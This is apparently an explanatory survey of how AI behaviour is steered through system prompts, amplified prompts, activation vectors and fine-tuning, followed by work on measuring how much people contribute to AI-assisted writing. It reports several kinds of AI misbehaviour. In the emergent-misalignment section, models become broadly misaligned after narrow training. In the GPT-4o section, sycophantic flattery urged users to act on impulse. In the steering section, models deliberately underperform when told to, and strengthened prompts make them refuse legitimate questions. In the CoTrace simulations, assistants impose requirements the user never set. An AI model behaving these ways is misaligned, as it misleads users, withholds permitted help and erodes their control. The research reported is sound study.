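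The researchers tested six open models on 32 traits. With one statement, Llama 3 8B moved an average of 0.22 toward a trait and 0.56 away from it, while IBM's Granite 7B moved only 0.05 and 0.16. To fall by 0.56, Llama must have started at 0.56 or higher on average, so it had at most 0.44 to gain and gained about half of that or more. Its high starting point therefore explains a good part of the difference between the two directions. The more advanced models generally moved further and needed fewer statements.

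A single line in the prompt can greatly change a model's manner. When Miehling and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B whether it often starts arguments, it said that it was a digital assistant without personal interactions. After they added one principle about ignoring other people's needs, it answered that it loved to stir the pot. But the study's main measurements use yes-or-no answers about one trait at a time, so they can't show whether a prompt that makes a model disagreeable also changes its politics.

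### Turning up a system prompt

A system prompt describes a persona but has no setting for how strongly the model should adopt it. Dong and colleagues add one. For every token, the model computes its scores twice, once with the designer's prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". If $z^{\text{sys}}$ and $z^{\text{def}}$ are the two sets of scores, the model draws the token from

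$$z = z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength, and at $\alpha = 0$ the model behaves as usual. Suppose Nell's sentence so far is "Iron melts when it gets". The next word can only be "to", which leads to the exact temperature, or "super", which leads to "super hot".

| | Score for "to" | Score for "super" | Chance of "super" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 5 | 0 | 0.7% |
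| Nell's prompt, $\alpha = 0$ | 3 | 2 | 27% |
| Nell's prompt, $\alpha = 1$ | 1 | 4 | 95% |

Nell's prompt had already moved the scores in the right direction, and the method moves them further. It can't help with a word whose score the prompt doesn't affect.

The most striking results came from asking models to do badly. Qwen-2.5-14B, told to play a student who struggles with maths, still solved 91% of a set of school problems. It solved 31.5% at $\alpha = 1$ and 11% at $\alpha = 2$. Dong and colleagues treat lower scores as better, but a real struggling student might solve 40%, so 11% could be too low to be realistic.

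Strengthening the prompt also had side effects. When Llama 3.1 8B was confined to one subject, it refused 18% of off-topic questions and accepted 99% of legitimate ones without strengthening. At $\alpha = 2$, it refused 81% of off-topic questions but accepted only 44% of legitimate ones. (According to the paper's text, acceptance stayed stable or rose, but the paper's table shows a fall for all five models.) On a test of precise instructions, such as length limits, every model improved at $\alpha = 1$, but four of the five did worse at $\alpha = 2$ than with no strengthening.

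Writing a longer prompt may be easier. Dong and colleagues repeated the persona test and added the two indices, which gives a maximum of 1 whatever the baseline. For Qwen-2.5-7B with one statement, raising $\alpha$ to 2 increased the total from 0.60 to 0.73, while five statements at ordinary strength scored 0.85. In all five models, five plain statements scored higher than one amplified statement. The extra statements also add very little computation, whereas computing the scores twice roughly doubles the work for each token.

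### Adding a direction to the model's internal states

Miehling and colleagues studied prompts, but they considered activation steering and further training generally more effective. Activation steering alters numbers inside the model. As a language model processes a token, it passes a long list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which changes the list. The list at a given layer is an internal state, $h$, and the last layer's state determines the scores for the possible next tokens.

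Suppose a developer wants a model to sound enthusiastic. She collects enthusiastic answers and flat ones, runs the model on both, and records the internal states at one layer. She then subtracts the average flat state from the average enthusiastic one:

$$v = \text{mean}(h^+) - \text{mean}(h^-)$$

The result, $v$, is a steering vector. Whenever the model generates a token, she adds a multiple of it at the same layer:

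$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The later layers process $h'$ as they would any other state. The model's parameters stay the same, and setting $\alpha$ to zero restores its original behaviour.

Real states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what happens. Let the enthusiastic answers have the states (5, 2) and (7, 4), and the flat ones (2, 1) and (4, 3). The averages are (6, 3) and (3, 2), so $v = (3, 1)$. Assume that an answer sounds enthusiastic once the first number reaches 4, and that it sticks to the question as long as the second is no higher than 3. A new question starts the model at (1, 1):

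| $\alpha$ | State | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | Flat |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 1.5) | Still flat |
| 1 | (4, 2) | Enthusiastic and to the point |
| 2 | (7, 3) | Enthusiastic and to the point |
| 3 | (10, 4) | Enthusiastic, but no longer about the question |

The second number rises because the enthusiastic examples also happened to differ from the flat ones in that respect. In this example, any multiple from 1 to 2 works. For a question that starts at (1, 2.5), no multiple works, because the answer still needs a multiple of at least 1 to be enthusiastic but becomes incoherent above 0.5.

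Real models fail in the same two ways. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of steering a model toward emojis and asking it what machine learning is. If the multiple is too small, the model gives an ordinary definition. With a suitable multiple, it adds emojis to the definition, and with one that is too large, it outputs only a row of emojis.

### Comparisons with prompting

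In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that prompting beat every form of activation steering they tried. They steered two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, toward 500 concepts. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for whether it expressed the concept, addressed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

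Prompting averaged 0.89, compared with 0.24 for the difference of means, the method described above. The best activation method, which learns its vector by training, reached 0.54. Each activation method used the best of 14 strengths for each concept, chosen on a separate set of instructions, so a badly chosen strength probably doesn't explain the gap. Prompting improved from about 0.71 with the smaller model to 1.07 with the larger one, while the difference of means stayed at about 0.24. Two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, but these results give no sign that activation steering catches up as models grow.

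The choice of concepts may have put activation steering at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues took them from the labels of a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates internal states into features. Fan and colleagues did not use the list because many entries were too specific, such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems". Steering with the autoencoder's own features scored only 0.17, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was because the features were poorly selected and labelled. With a better procedure, they came close to the score of LoRA, a form of further training that scored 0.62 in AxBench, but remained behind prompting.

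*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* used goals that its researchers designed for steering, at each of its three levels of control. These are its overall scores for sentiment on Gemma 2 9B, from 0 to 4, each averaged over eight goals:

| Level, with an example | Difference of means | Trained vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to express: enthusiasm | 2.92 | 3.21 | 3.18 |
| How to express it: celebratory emphasis | 2.68 | 2.53 | 3.39 |
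| Exact wording: the word "hooray" | 0.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |

A vector does about as well as a prompt for the broad goals, but the difference of means fails almost completely for exact wording. The pattern is similar for personality and language features. One likely reason is that the vector pushes every token in the same direction, whereas "hooray" has to appear once, in a suitable place. Fan and colleagues similarly found that steering worked less often for surface features, such as emojis and capital letters, than for broader ones, such as the manner of a caring friend.

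### Why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that a steering vector with a good average effect can do nothing on some inputs and have the opposite of the intended effect on others. To find the cause, he tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed the same way.

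In the two-number example, both pairs differ by (3, 1), so the vector matches both differences exactly. If the enthusiastic states had been (8, −1) and (4, 7), the pairs would have differed by (6, −2) and (0, 4). The average would still be (3, 1), but it would match neither difference. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average similarity between the differences and the vector falls from 1 in the first case to about 0.56 in the second. A developer can calculate this before steering the model. Braun concludes that many behaviours don't correspond to a single straight direction inside the model, which would mean that no multiple of the vector can fix the problem. His evidence comes from one old model and multiple-choice answers.

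Fan and colleagues tried to predict steering failures while the model was still generating. They produced 1.42 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts, and had a language model label each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered. Only 11% to 23% of the answers were successful, depending on the model and method. These rates understate how well steering works at a well-chosen strength, because they include every strength tested, many of them far too weak or too strong. But the range of strengths that worked varied so much between concepts that a developer would have to search for it again for each concept.

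The predictor shortens the search because it needs only the first few tokens of the steered answer. The model processes the same tokens again without steering, and the predictor compares the model's internal states with and without steering at several layers to predict which of the three outcomes will occur. With the difference of means, its macro-F1 score was about 0.80 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones, where 1 is perfect. Macro-F1 gives the three outcomes equal weight and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A developer can therefore abandon most of the multiples that would fail without generating or judging full answers.

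Searching for the best steering strength may not help if conditions change afterward. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) fixed one strength for each method and then altered the prompts. On one measure of whether Llama 2 7B Chat gave the intended answers to questions about hallucination, steering raised the score from 0.59 to 0.78. Adding a role for the model to play cut it to 0.67, erasing more than half of the gain. Some other combinations of model and method lost little or nothing.

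Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to the goal. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things. Some activation methods made the model express the target concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of these caused more side effects overall. The overall figure gives eleven measures equal weight, so a developer who cares only about mathematics might rank the methods differently.

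Activation steering did more damage when the prompts were not in English. On the smaller model, the difference-of-means method raised the score for the target concept by 0.31 points out of 2, both in English and in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. But the score for addressing the instruction fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages. Prompting added about three times as much of the concept and lowered the instruction score by 0.11 points in English and 0.20 in the other languages. Yang and colleagues still see a use for activation steering because its strength is adjustable.

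Nearly all of these experiments used small models from 2024 or earlier, because researchers need access to a model's internals and larger models are expensive to run thousands of times. Only the developers of current commercial models could run the same tests on them.

### Further training

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects requests paired with the answers she wants, and training adjusts the parameters to make each token of those answers more probable. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of example answers, as in the experiments on reading difficulty and formality.

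Adjusting every parameter of a large model is expensive, so developers often use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer transforms its state by multiplying it by a large grid of numbers, $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin grids:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds almost 17 million numbers. In the smallest version, called rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so training sets only 8,192 numbers. The developer can also later remove $BA$ to restore the original model.

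A steering vector makes the same change to every state, while a trained model can respond differently to different questions. This may be why LoRA did so much better than the difference of means in AxBench, even though LoRA trained on only the positive half of the 144 examples per concept that the difference of means used. But the developer specifies answers only for her training examples, and training also changes how the model answers everything else.

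### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case of this, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to complete code insecurely. According to the summary of their work in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this training could make a model broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, none of which involve code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. It differs from a jailbreak because the model may still refuse directly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only for refusals could miss it.

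Later researchers produced the same effect without insecure code, by training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. A single rank-1 LoRA was enough. Changing a few thousand numbers to teach a model one narrow habit can therefore affect its answers on subjects that the training didn't cover.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer part of an explanation in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They found that the narrow training shifted internal states in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions, roughly as if it had added a steering vector to everything. This fits with the success of rank-1 LoRA and with the finding in the title of *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, but it doesn't prove that the shift causes the bad answers.

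The misalignment was also uneven. The model's internal states before the narrow training could help predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterward, so the outcome depended partly on the model the developer started with. Zhang and colleagues also tried different training schedules, but found no clear case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. Other researchers are testing an added training penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the original model.

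### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the second case, the developer was trying to please its users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

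OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and helpful. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

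Changes to the reward that are harmless individually can add up to favor flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change of the same size raises their share to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Either change would have passed a test on its own. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

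OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release of the sycophantic model. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. Users' approval was a poor way to detect the problem if it had helped to cause it.

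By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, a more complete remedy that took about 24 hours.

This explanation comes from the developer, OpenAI, which said only that the changes "may have played a part." Its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that no single default can suit all of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. Unlike a prompt, which affects the person or application that uses it, an update to the default model affects everyone, including people who were happy with the old one.

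### Choosing a method

| | Who can use it | Cost | Precision | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Anyone who can set one | A little writing and testing | Can specify exact words, but the default manner may persist | Delete it |
| Strengthened system prompt | Whoever runs the model and can change its scores | About twice the computation per token | Adjustable, but too much strength disrupts other instructions | Set $\alpha$ to 0 |
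| Activation steering | Whoever can change the model's internal states | Examples and a search for the right multiple | Good for some broad qualities, poor for exact wording | Set $\alpha$ to 0 |
| Further training | Whoever can train the model | Examples, computation and broad testing | Can be high on the target, with unpredictable effects elsewhere | Remove the LoRA or restore a saved copy |

A model changed by any of the four methods is easy to restore, but restoring it does not reverse the effects it has already had. Bringing back the old GPT-4o, for example, did not help a person who had acted on the new version's encouragement that weekend. The more people a change reaches, the more testing it needs before release, and the testing has to cover behaviour that nobody meant to change.

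The designer should begin by giving Nell a longer system prompt with several sample answers, one of them to a question a six-year-old couldn't answer. If Nell still recites melting points, a developer with access to an open model could try strengthening the prompt. Training would make sense only if the festival wanted to keep Nell for years and could afford to test her on far more than questions about the harbour.

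Activation steering would be worth trying if the festival wanted a slider for how excitable Nell sounds, which is a broad quality with no exact wording. The developer would have to limit the slider's range and test that range again for visitors who write in Spanish.

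## How much of the output comes from the person

A developer could use a slider with eleven positions to set how excitable Nell sounds in every answer. The developer makes that one decision, and the model determines everything else, including every word. In *Endless Forms Most Similar*, Max Kreminski (2025) argues that much the same happens whenever someone turns a short prompt into a long story or a detailed picture. Kreminski, who works at Santa Clara University and the image-generation company Midjourney, calls this "the dearth of the author".

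### A thinly spread intent

Kreminski estimates that a person who writes a 1,500-word story without AI makes at least 1,500 or so decisions. Grammar forces some of the words, but the writer also has to choose characters, a setting and an order of events. She can't make the story longer without deciding what to add, so the length of a text used to be a fair guide to how many decisions its author had made. It no longer is, because a model can expand one sentence into 1,500 words, filling in whatever the user left undecided. Kreminski illustrates this with four pictures generated from the prompt "cat pirate". They show a typical cat as a typical pirate, so a viewer can learn little from them except that someone asked for a cat pirate.

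Kreminski uses "intent" broadly, to mean a "gradually evolving cloud of mental and emotional factors" that leads an artist to make something and accept it as worth showing. It includes goals that the artist can't put into words and goals that form during the exchange. Because the definition covers hunches and afterthoughts, a critic can't attribute the dearth of intent to their exclusion. But by this definition even someone who happily accepts the first cat pirate has some intent, so we have to ask how much intent a person has.

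It is hard to tell from the output how much the person contributed. For example, a finished picture doesn't show whether its maker kept the first version or rejected dozens. Kreminski thinks this is why many people call AI art "soulless" while those who work hard at it can't understand the criticism.

### What the prompt and the seed determine

To make the argument precise, Kreminski uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data without any input. *The Complexity of Things* (2012) introduces the idea with two strings of 50 binary digits. One repeats "10" 25 times, and the other has no obvious pattern. Coin tosses would produce each string with probability $2^{-50}$, but a short instruction describes the first, while the second may have no description shorter than itself. No program can calculate this complexity for every string,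 but the length of any program that outputs the data is an upper limit, which is enough for this argument.

Suppose the model $m$ and its settings are fixed. The prompt $x$ and the seed $s$ then determine the output $y$, so a program that can call the model needs only those two to reproduce it:

$$K(y \mid m) \le |x| + |s| + c$$

Here $K(y \mid m)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $y$ when given the model $m$, $|x|$ and $|s|$ are the lengths of the prompt and the seed in bits, and $c$ is the constant length of the instructions that run the model.

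The designer's first prompt, "poster of a lighthouse at dusk", has 30 characters, or 240 bits at 8 bits each. A 32-bit seed brings the total to 272 bits. An uncompressed picture 1,024 pixels square takes about 25 million bits. The 272 bits select one of the pictures the model can produce, and the model supplies everything else in it.

Even 272 bits overstates the designer's contribution, because English is predictable. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Shannon's estimate that a printed letter carries only about 1 bit of information. At that rate, her prompt carries about 30 bits, slightly fewer than the seed. Kreminski leaves out the seed because it adds a similar amount every time. That is reasonable when comparing a short prompt with a long one, but the seed should be counted when asking how much of the poster came from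 her.

Chance affects a language model's output less when few continuations are plausible. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this with a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens. A random choice among four equally likely tokens adds 2 bits of information to the output, while a single possible token leaves nothing to chance. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that post-training sharply concentrates the probability. An assistant's text therefore depends less on the random seed and more on the model.

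Kreminski adapts the argument from *Why Oatmeal is Cheap* (Rabii and Cook, 2023), which studies programs that generate content for games. Rabii and Cook proved a relationship between the number of things a generator can produce and the complexity of the most complex one. They assume an ideal generator, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Real models don't meet this condition, since an extra space in a prompt may change nothing. But that only reduces the number of different outputs, so the upper limit still holds.

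The inequality limits how many different pictures a user can get from prompts of a given length. Kreminski goes too far in also writing that the information in the prompt sets the complexity of the most complex thing the whole system can produce. A large model contains billions of bits, far more than any one picture needs, so it could produce a very intricate picture from an empty prompt. The inequality also doesn't prove that the pictures will look alike, since 30 bits are enough to choose among a billion pictures.

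### Getting more from the person

Kreminski's remedies can be grouped using the same division into model, seed and prompt. Artists can put their own decisions into the model by training it themselves, as Helena Sarin has done for years with her photographs and drawings, but few artists have the skill or enough material. Fine-tuning an existing model is easier, though most of what shapes the output still comes from the original training. Developers can make sampling more varied or add random keywords to the prompt. Either may help someone who is stuck, but the added information comes from chance and can leave the user with less control.

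Another remedy is to give the user something she can't publish as it stands. A writing tool might return questions, a plot outline, criticism, or prose with deliberate gaps, so that she has to make some decisions to finish the piece. A tool could also infer what she wants from her behaviour, but Kreminski warns that an early wrong guess may shape the next outputs, and her response to them may then seem to confirm it.

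Kreminski prefers to help the user make a vague idea more specific before the model fills in the rest, a remedy the essay calls "lensing the imagination". A person who asks for a cat pirate story might first have to pick a breed, or say whether the pirates are oppressors of press-ganged mice, cuddly islanders or cunning raiders of human settlements. Kreminski argues that, of the remedies in the essay, only getting more input from users can make their results more varied without reducing their control.

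But the tool wrote those three options, and its suggestions can change what the user wants. Kreminski recognises this danger and says the questions should avoid pushing users toward the ideas the model tends to produce. The essay doesn't test whether the questions can avoid this, but it recommends a good test, in which one group of people make something to express a particular intent and another group describe what they get from it. If the descriptions match the intent, the tool has preserved it.

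### Fifty choices

A person can also add information without typing. Suppose the novelist who asks for four continuations at a time chooses one 50 times and changes nothing else. Choosing one of four equally likely options supplies $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so her 50 choices supply at most 100 bits. Users of such tools call these "bits of selection".

If the model would write a particular continuation with probability $q$ on a single try, the chance that it appears among four tries is at most $4q$. Even if the novelist always chooses it when it appears, she makes it at most four times likelier. Over 50 rounds, she can make a particular story at most $4^{50} = 2^{100}$ times likelier than if the model had written alone.

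How does this compare with the information in the whole story? If each continuation is 50 tokens long, the story has 2,500 tokens. Zhong and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B predict each token of 925 human-written stories from the tokens before it. The average surprise was 2.56 nats, another unit of information, which is about 3.7 bits. At that rate, the novelist's story contains

$$2{,}500 \times 3.7 \approx 9{,}200 \text{ bits}$$

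and her choices supply at most 1.1% of them.

The total is probably too high. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that for most kinds of text, models predicted the next character better as they saw more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. An average over shorter texts therefore overstates the information in a long one. Model-written text also tends to be easier for a model to predict. But even at 1 bit per token, the story would contain 2,500 bits and the novelist's share would be at most 4%.

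As with variations of a picture, more options would add work faster than information. She would have to read 1,024 continuations to supply 10 bits with one choice. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, gives a tally for a real picture, a staring eye in a jar made with Midjourney:

| Source | Bits, at most |
|---|---|
| Text prompt of about eight words | 20 |
| Five to ten rounds of choosing among four pictures | 20 |
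| Personalisation from over 9,000 earlier ratings | 13 |
| Style reference, inpainting and upscaling | 12 |
| Total | 65 |

Gwern estimates the usual blog illustration, the first result from a prompt of one to three words, at under 10 bits. The eye in a jar has about six times as much information, but Gwern guesses that it took closer to a hundred times the work. These numbers are rough. For example, the 13 bits for personalisation are the logarithm of the number of ratings, as though Gwern had made one choice among 9,000 things. If each rating was a choice between two pictures, the ratings could carry 9,000 bits about Gwern's taste, but few of those would be relevant to the eye.

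The count also depends on whether it includes alternatives the person tried and rejected. Suppose the novelist tries 100 other endings and goes back to the one she had. Counting only the choices that led to the finished story still gives 2 bits for the ending, but she has picked it out of 101, which takes more than 6 bits. A reader can't tell from the text how many endings she rejected. According to the preface to *language ex machina*, a model wrote the essay from a single heading, while a person selected text in Loom, a program for browsing alternative continuations, and made a few small edits. Nobody could calculate how many bits that person contributed without a record of those choices.

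### When bits and intentions come apart

Every bit counts equally, however much or little it changes the story. In one round, the novelist chooses whether the lighthouse keeper's daughter boards the ferry or stays on the island, and that 1 bit settles the second half of the story. In the other 49 rounds, the novelist may only be choosing between thick fog and heavy fog. *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* (2016) retells Kate Compton's joke about "procedural oatmeal", which makes a similar point about generated games. It is easy to pour 10,000 bowls of oatmeal with every oat in a different place, but very hard to make anyone care about the difference.

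More strangely, the measure can give a person more credit for careless choices than for careful ones. If the novelist rolls a four-sided die in every round, her choices supply the full 100 bits, because nobody could have predicted them. If she instead reads every continuation closely and reliably rejects the sentimental ones, a friend who knows her taste might give one option a 70% chance and each of the others 10%. Each choice then supplies only about 1.4 bits, or 68 bits over the whole story.

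Bits of selection are best used as an upper limit on how much a person decided. If someone supplied at most 2 bits, she can't have decided most of the details, whatever she felt while choosing. If she supplied 100, she may have decided a great deal or nothing. Showing her the same options again in a new order would help distinguish these cases, because a random choice among four options would match the earlier one only a quarter of the time.

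Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use information to measure the effect of a prompt instead. Let $I(y)$ be how surprising a text is to a model without the prompt, and $I(y \mid x)$ how surprising it is with it. The person's share is the proportion of the surprise that the prompt removes:

$$\phi = \frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}$$

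Researchers gave language models news stories, poems and two kinds of abstract to polish, and also asked them to write new versions from only a summary, a title or a subject. The measured human share of the output fell as the input became less detailed. In two examples from real chats, an editing request scored 93% and a creative-writing request 16%. Human annotators agreed with the measure 96% of the time about which of two cases had more human contribution, but the researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

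The formula works poorly when a user asks for the words of the French national anthem. Her short prompt makes the lyrics almost certain, so $I(y \mid x)$ falls close to zero and her share is nearly 100%, although by Kreminski's reasoning she has decided almost nothing about a long text. This happens because the formula divides the output between the prompt and chance, with no share for information already stored in the model. It would also credit a user with an article she had copied from someone else and pasted in for polishing. Xie and colleagues warn against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality.

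### Counting requirements instead of bits

In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) measure contributions to the goal. Their program, CoTrace, uses language models to identify each desired outcome in a conversation, such as a one-day itinerary for Manhattan, and break it into requirements that can be checked separately, such as a rest stop after lunch. It then breaks the messages into actions and labels each one as shaping the goal, carrying it out or doing something else.

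Next, CoTrace looks for the actions that led to each requirement. If the model asks whether the walk is too long and the user replies that she wants a rest stop, she has created the requirement directly and the model has influenced it indirectly. Each action $a$ gets a score $w(a, r)$ for its influence on requirement $r$. The contribution of a participant $p$ in role $\rho$ is the sum over that participant's actions in the role:

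$$M(p, \rho, r) = \sum_{\substack{a \text{ by } p \\ \text{role}(a) = \rho}} w(a, r)$$

The program adds up these scores across the requirements. When the researchers checked samples by hand, the program's goals, requirements and influence labels were right more than 90% of the time.

Researchers applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. People did 75% to 89% of the work of shaping the goals, and models did nearly all of the work of carrying them out. But models contributed more to shaping the goals as they became more specific. Models introduced 33% of the individual requirements in writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

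These figures and the novelist's 1% can both be true of the same story. Suppose she asks for a story about a keeper's daughter who stays on the island, with no villain and an unhappy ending, and the model adds only that it should be in the past tense. She has set most of the requirements but written hardly any of the words. CoTrace counts only explicit requirements, so it leaves out the thousands of small decisions in a text. It also doesn't weight requirements by importance, so the unhappy ending and the past tense may count about the same.

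Kim, Mindel and colleagues then tried to change who set the requirements. They ran simulations in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro played both the user and the assistant, and gave the simulated user different advice about how to behave:

| Simulated user | Requirements from the user | Requirements from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No special advice | 69% | 31% |
| May steer with open questions and invitations | 49% | 51% |
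| May leave requests vague | 30% | 70% |

When a user was vague, the assistant supplied its own constraints, so the work ended up with no fewer of them. In one session, the user suggested that two mathematical problems might be relevant to a survey of related work, and the assistant decided that the survey had to be a single flowing narrative without subheadings. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Vagueness raised the assistant's share by 39 points overall, but by only 32 in a chat setting and 18 in an agent setting, so the overall figure may depend on how the researchers pooled the sessions.

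The assistant's direct contribution also depended on the interface. It contributed directly to 24.5% of the requirements when it could use its tools without sending a message first, and to 42.9% when it had to send one before every tool call. The increase apparently came from the assistant using the messages to set out plans and propose next steps. An agent that works silently may therefore look less influential in CoTrace even if it makes just as many decisions.

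None of this clearly improved the work. The number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with output quality (−0.002). The assistants met 75% of their own requirements and 63% of the user's, but they carried out many of their own in the same turn they introduced them. Excluding those, they met 61.5% of their own.

The researchers also showed ten people an analysis of their own travel-planning chats. After seeing it, the participants rated their share of carrying out the work an average of 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale. Their average ratings of who had shaped the goals changed much less, with slightly less credit going to the model. Nine of the ten still said they had noticed something new, and one, who agreed with the final plan, remarked, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". These results are only suggestive, because the sample was small and the scores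 on the screen could have influenced the participants' answers.

People who look at the same record can disagree about how much credit the person deserves. Two graduate students acting as teaching assistants used CoTrace to review a student's conversations with a language model about an assignment. They identified broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave the student a score of 0 while the other left the original score of 100 unchanged.

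## Who steers when people and an AI both contribute

Someone can contribute little to joint work and still control it. Control depends on who sets the goal, who makes proposals, who chooses among them and who can stop the work. The novelist who picks one of four continuations 50 times supplies about 1% of the information in her story, but she, unlike the model, can discard it at any time. A magazine editor who commissions an article sets its subject and can cancel it, although the writer proposes nearly every sentence.

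AI systems divide these powers in different ways. Cobbie, a robot that sketches on paper with a person, proposes ideas meant to change her thinking, but she decides when and where it draws. NOISA monitors how engaged musicians are while they improvise and adds a melody when their engagement drops, so the system decides when to contribute. Both examples come from *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 62 papers and found that high user control brings greater satisfaction, trust and sense of ownership. These findings describe how people feel about control, and a person can feel that she owns a story whose plot came mostly from the model.

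### Autonomy, initiative and authority

In *MOSAAIC*, Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld (2025) reviewed 172 papers and proposed a more detailed scheme. They define control as "the power to determine, initiate, and direct the process of co-creation" and divide it into autonomy (the freedom to choose one's own creative actions), initiative (contributing without waiting for a request) and authority (the power to make decisions and direct the process). Each can lie with the person, the AI or both.

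The three can be split between the person and the AI. If a drawing program keeps suggesting ideas that the artist is free to ignore, the AI has the initiative and the artist has the autonomy. The roles are reversed if a storytelling program waits for a person to enter a one-line theme and then writes the whole story without letting them adjust it.

Two of the researchers rated six systems on this scheme:

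| System | Autonomy | Initiative | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reframer, a drawing tool | Human | Human | Human |
| ChatGPT, used for writing | Shared | Human | Human |
| Cyborg, a theatre show with AI-written lines | Shared | Human | Human |
| Snake Story, a storytelling game | Shared | Shared | Human |
| LuminAI, a virtual dance partner | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Shimon, a robot marimba player | Shared | Shared | Shared |

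None of the six systems gives the AI full control of anything. People share authority with the AI only in the two systems that improvise, and Issak and colleagues point out that improvisation leaves no finished work over which anyone could have the final say. The sample is small, and the researchers started with systems they already knew, so it is weak evidence about AI systems in general.

Each rating also applies to a system as a whole, but authority depends partly on how someone uses it. ChatGPT is rated "human" because the user sets the final goal and decides what to keep. That fits the novelist, but not someone who types "write something nice for Taylor" and sends whatever comes back. In the CoTrace simulations, the assistant supplied 70% of the requirements when the user was vague.

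Issak and colleagues credit the AI in Snake Story with steering the story in unexpected directions, which counts toward shared autonomy. They also rate authority as fully human, because the player dictates how the story progresses and ends. These ratings can both be right. If the model proposes a shipwreck that the player hadn't thought of and she accepts it, she had authority throughout, even though the new direction was the model's idea.

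### Loom and "the only one steering"

Kees and Janus (2023) propose in *Cyborgism* to speed up AI alignment research by using language models to extend people's thinking instead of handing the work to autonomous agents. Their "cyborg" is a person who operates a model through specialised tools and knows its behaviour intimately. They make the stronger claim that she is in control not just because she is the most powerful part of the system but because "the human is the only one steering".

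Their main example of such a tool is Loom, which stores text as a branching tree. Suppose the novelist has written up to the ferry's arrival. Loom generates several continuations, and she follows the one in which the keeper's daughter hides. Two paragraphs later the story has become dull, so she returns to the ferry's arrival, generates more continuations and follows another. Loom keeps the abandoned branch in case she wants it later. She can also edit the text at any point.

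Janus describes generating from a handful to more than 100 continuations, choosing one, and then branching again, usually within a paragraph. Janus writes little by hand, often only half a sentence or a single word. The largest tree of continuations made this way has about 10,000 pages, and the longest path through it has about 300.

The claim that the person is "the only one steering" rests on two premises. The first is that a base model has no goals of its own. It predicts how a text would continue, and Kees and Janus say that it never deliberately makes a less accurate prediction to reach a goal. The second is that the person chooses every branch. If both are true, it seems to follow that the person provides all of the text's direction.

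### A model can have habits without having goals

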